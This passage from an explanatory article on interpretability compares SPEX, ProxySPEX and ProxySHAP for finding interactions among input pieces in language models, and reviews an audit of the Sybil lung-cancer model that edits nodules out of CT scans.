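Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require operations such as counting and adding, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores below are R² on random removals. The additive column gives the better score of LIME and a plain linear fit. The middle column gives the best score from a method that tries every group up to a fixed size, where they could run one.

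| Task | Input length | Additive | All small groups | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
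| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The low additive scores are good evidence of interactions. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, a linear model of 15 sentences misses 62% of the variance. Most of that must come from interactions between sentences, because with at least 16,000 model calls per input the linear model has very little fitting error. Such interactions are plausible for questions that need several facts at once.

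SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because trying every combination of missing words would have taken fewer calls. A text of 14 words has 16,384 such combinations, and SPEX made 21,504 calls. Its advantage on long inputs matters more, and ranges from 0.04 to 0.24 in the table.

SHAP did much worse than the other additive methods, with an R² of 0.62 on the shortest reviews and −17 on the longest. A negative R² means the explanation predicts the model's output worse than the average output would. As the earlier example of Kernel SHAP showed, Shapley values need not fit the model's output when some features are missing, and estimation error may have made the scores worse.

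Interactions can also suggest why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two appearances of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Llama 3.2 3B was wrong about as often, but its largest interactions involved other words, including "you haven't yet".

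### ProxySPEX and later tests

SPEX needs 31,488 calls for a context of 98 sentences at the setting used in the table. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it uses another regularity. When a group of pieces is important, the smaller groups made by leaving out one piece are usually important too. This held more than 80% of the time in the paper's samples of film reviews and captioned images.

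ProxySPEX removes pieces of the input at random, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and calculates coefficients for groups of pieces from the trees. Trees work well when the members of an important group also matter separately, because they can split on one piece first and then on another. They do badly when a group matters but its members don't matter separately, as with the product 2ab. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations.

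ProxySPEX was tested on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. On average, it predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model of the kind ContextCite uses, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. For 98 sentences, its test budgets would be between 1,300 and 5,200 calls, far more than ContextCite's 32. About 200 coefficients preserved the fidelity of the full set, but a list of 200 interactions is hard for a person to read.

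*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 54 datasets, including text and images. ProxySPEX was the most accurate earlier method for estimating interactions with few model calls. The paper's own method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors, often by orders of magnitude.

They also object that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, not those of the model being explained. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the trees and the model. But the correction becomes noisier with more pieces and larger groups, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 pieces. For a long prompt, the accuracy of the explanation therefore still depends on how well the trees match the language model.

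The comparison with human judgement is weaker evidence. People marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX's top groups contained more of these sentences than other methods' did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are flat lists, so they can't confirm that the model combined the pieces as described in SPEX's explanation. It adds that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets. The marked sentences also show what a reader needs, which may differ from what the model used.

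### The Sybil audit

Blurring or blacking out part of a medical scan creates an image that no scanner would produce. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic edits to examine Sybil, a neural network that predicts a person's lung cancer risk from one CT scan. The pieces it edits are lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous.

To remove a nodule, they cut it out and have a generative model fill the gap. Because nodules take up a tiny share of the lungs, the model has learned to fill such gaps with healthy tissue. Two radiologists tried to tell 20 real samples of healthy tissue from 20 synthetic ones and were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

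A neural network might still react to traces of the replacement that radiologists can't see. To check, Sobieski and colleagues replaced random parts of the lungs that contained no nodules and that Sybil's attention did not highlight. Sybil's output hardly changed, so the replacement process alone probably doesn't explain the effects of removing nodules.

For each scan, they assume that

log-odds of cancer ≈ background + a contribution for each nodule + a term for each pair of nodules

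The background is Sybil's output with every nodule removed. The additive form was tested by running Sybil on every combination of nodules, which takes 32 runs for five nodules, and calculating R² over the combinations. On two datasets, the single-nodule contributions alone fitted Sybil's output almost perfectly in most cases. Adding contributions from pairs of nodules corrected the fit in nearly all the other cases. Those that remained were mostly scans with unusually large nodules, which the generative model replaced poorly.

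Some of these fits would have been perfect for any network. A scan with one nodule has only two versions, with and without the nodule, so a background term and one contribution always match both. With two nodules, adding the pair term always matches all four versions. Testing whether the contributions add up therefore requires scans with at least two nodules, and testing whether pair terms are enough requires at least three. Sobieski and colleagues report results for whole datasets, so it is unclear what share of the scans could be used for either test.

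They conclude that Sybil treats nodules as units independent of the background. The fit can't establish this, because it estimates contributions separately for each scan. Their second experiment is evidence against the conclusion. They inserted the same 20 nodules at many positions in 12 patients' scans, and the average change in log-odds differed significantly between patients. A nodule's contribution therefore depends partly on the rest of the scan.

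The audit's most useful findings come from individual edits and don't require the additive form to hold everywhere:

- In one patient without cancer, two ECG electrodes on the chest accounted for half the predicted risk.
- In another scan, a strong influence came from an object that looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown.
- In one patient with cancer, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but almost all of it came from the background. The nodules' separate contributions lowered the risk, and their interaction cancelled this out.
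- Inserted nodules tended to raise the risk less near the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The effect was strongest for malignant nodules, and a common type of lung cancer usually starts in that area.

Sybil also reacted more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, which agrees with established clinical risk models.

### Edits to the input and the network's computation

All these methods describe how a model's output changes when someone edits its input, not the network's internal steps. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before researchers use other methods to study how the model computes with them.

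ContextCite can give a low score to context that influenced a statement through an earlier part of the response. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. To explain the second statement, ContextCite keeps the first one in place, so removing the year from the context may have no effect. The resulting low score is correct for that edit, but it doesn't reflect that the year reached the second statement through the first.

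Editing parts of the network gets closer to its computation. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They switched off random sets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Choosing which heads to keep using the interactions ProxySPEX found between them produced more accurate models than choosing with a linear explanation. The method identifies which heads matter together, but not what any of them computes.

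Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil responds weakly near the pleura because its layers add zeros around the edges of their input (zero padding), which is known to weaken signals there. Inserting nodules can show where Sybil is less sensitive, but testing this explanation would require examining the signals inside the network or retraining it with different padding.
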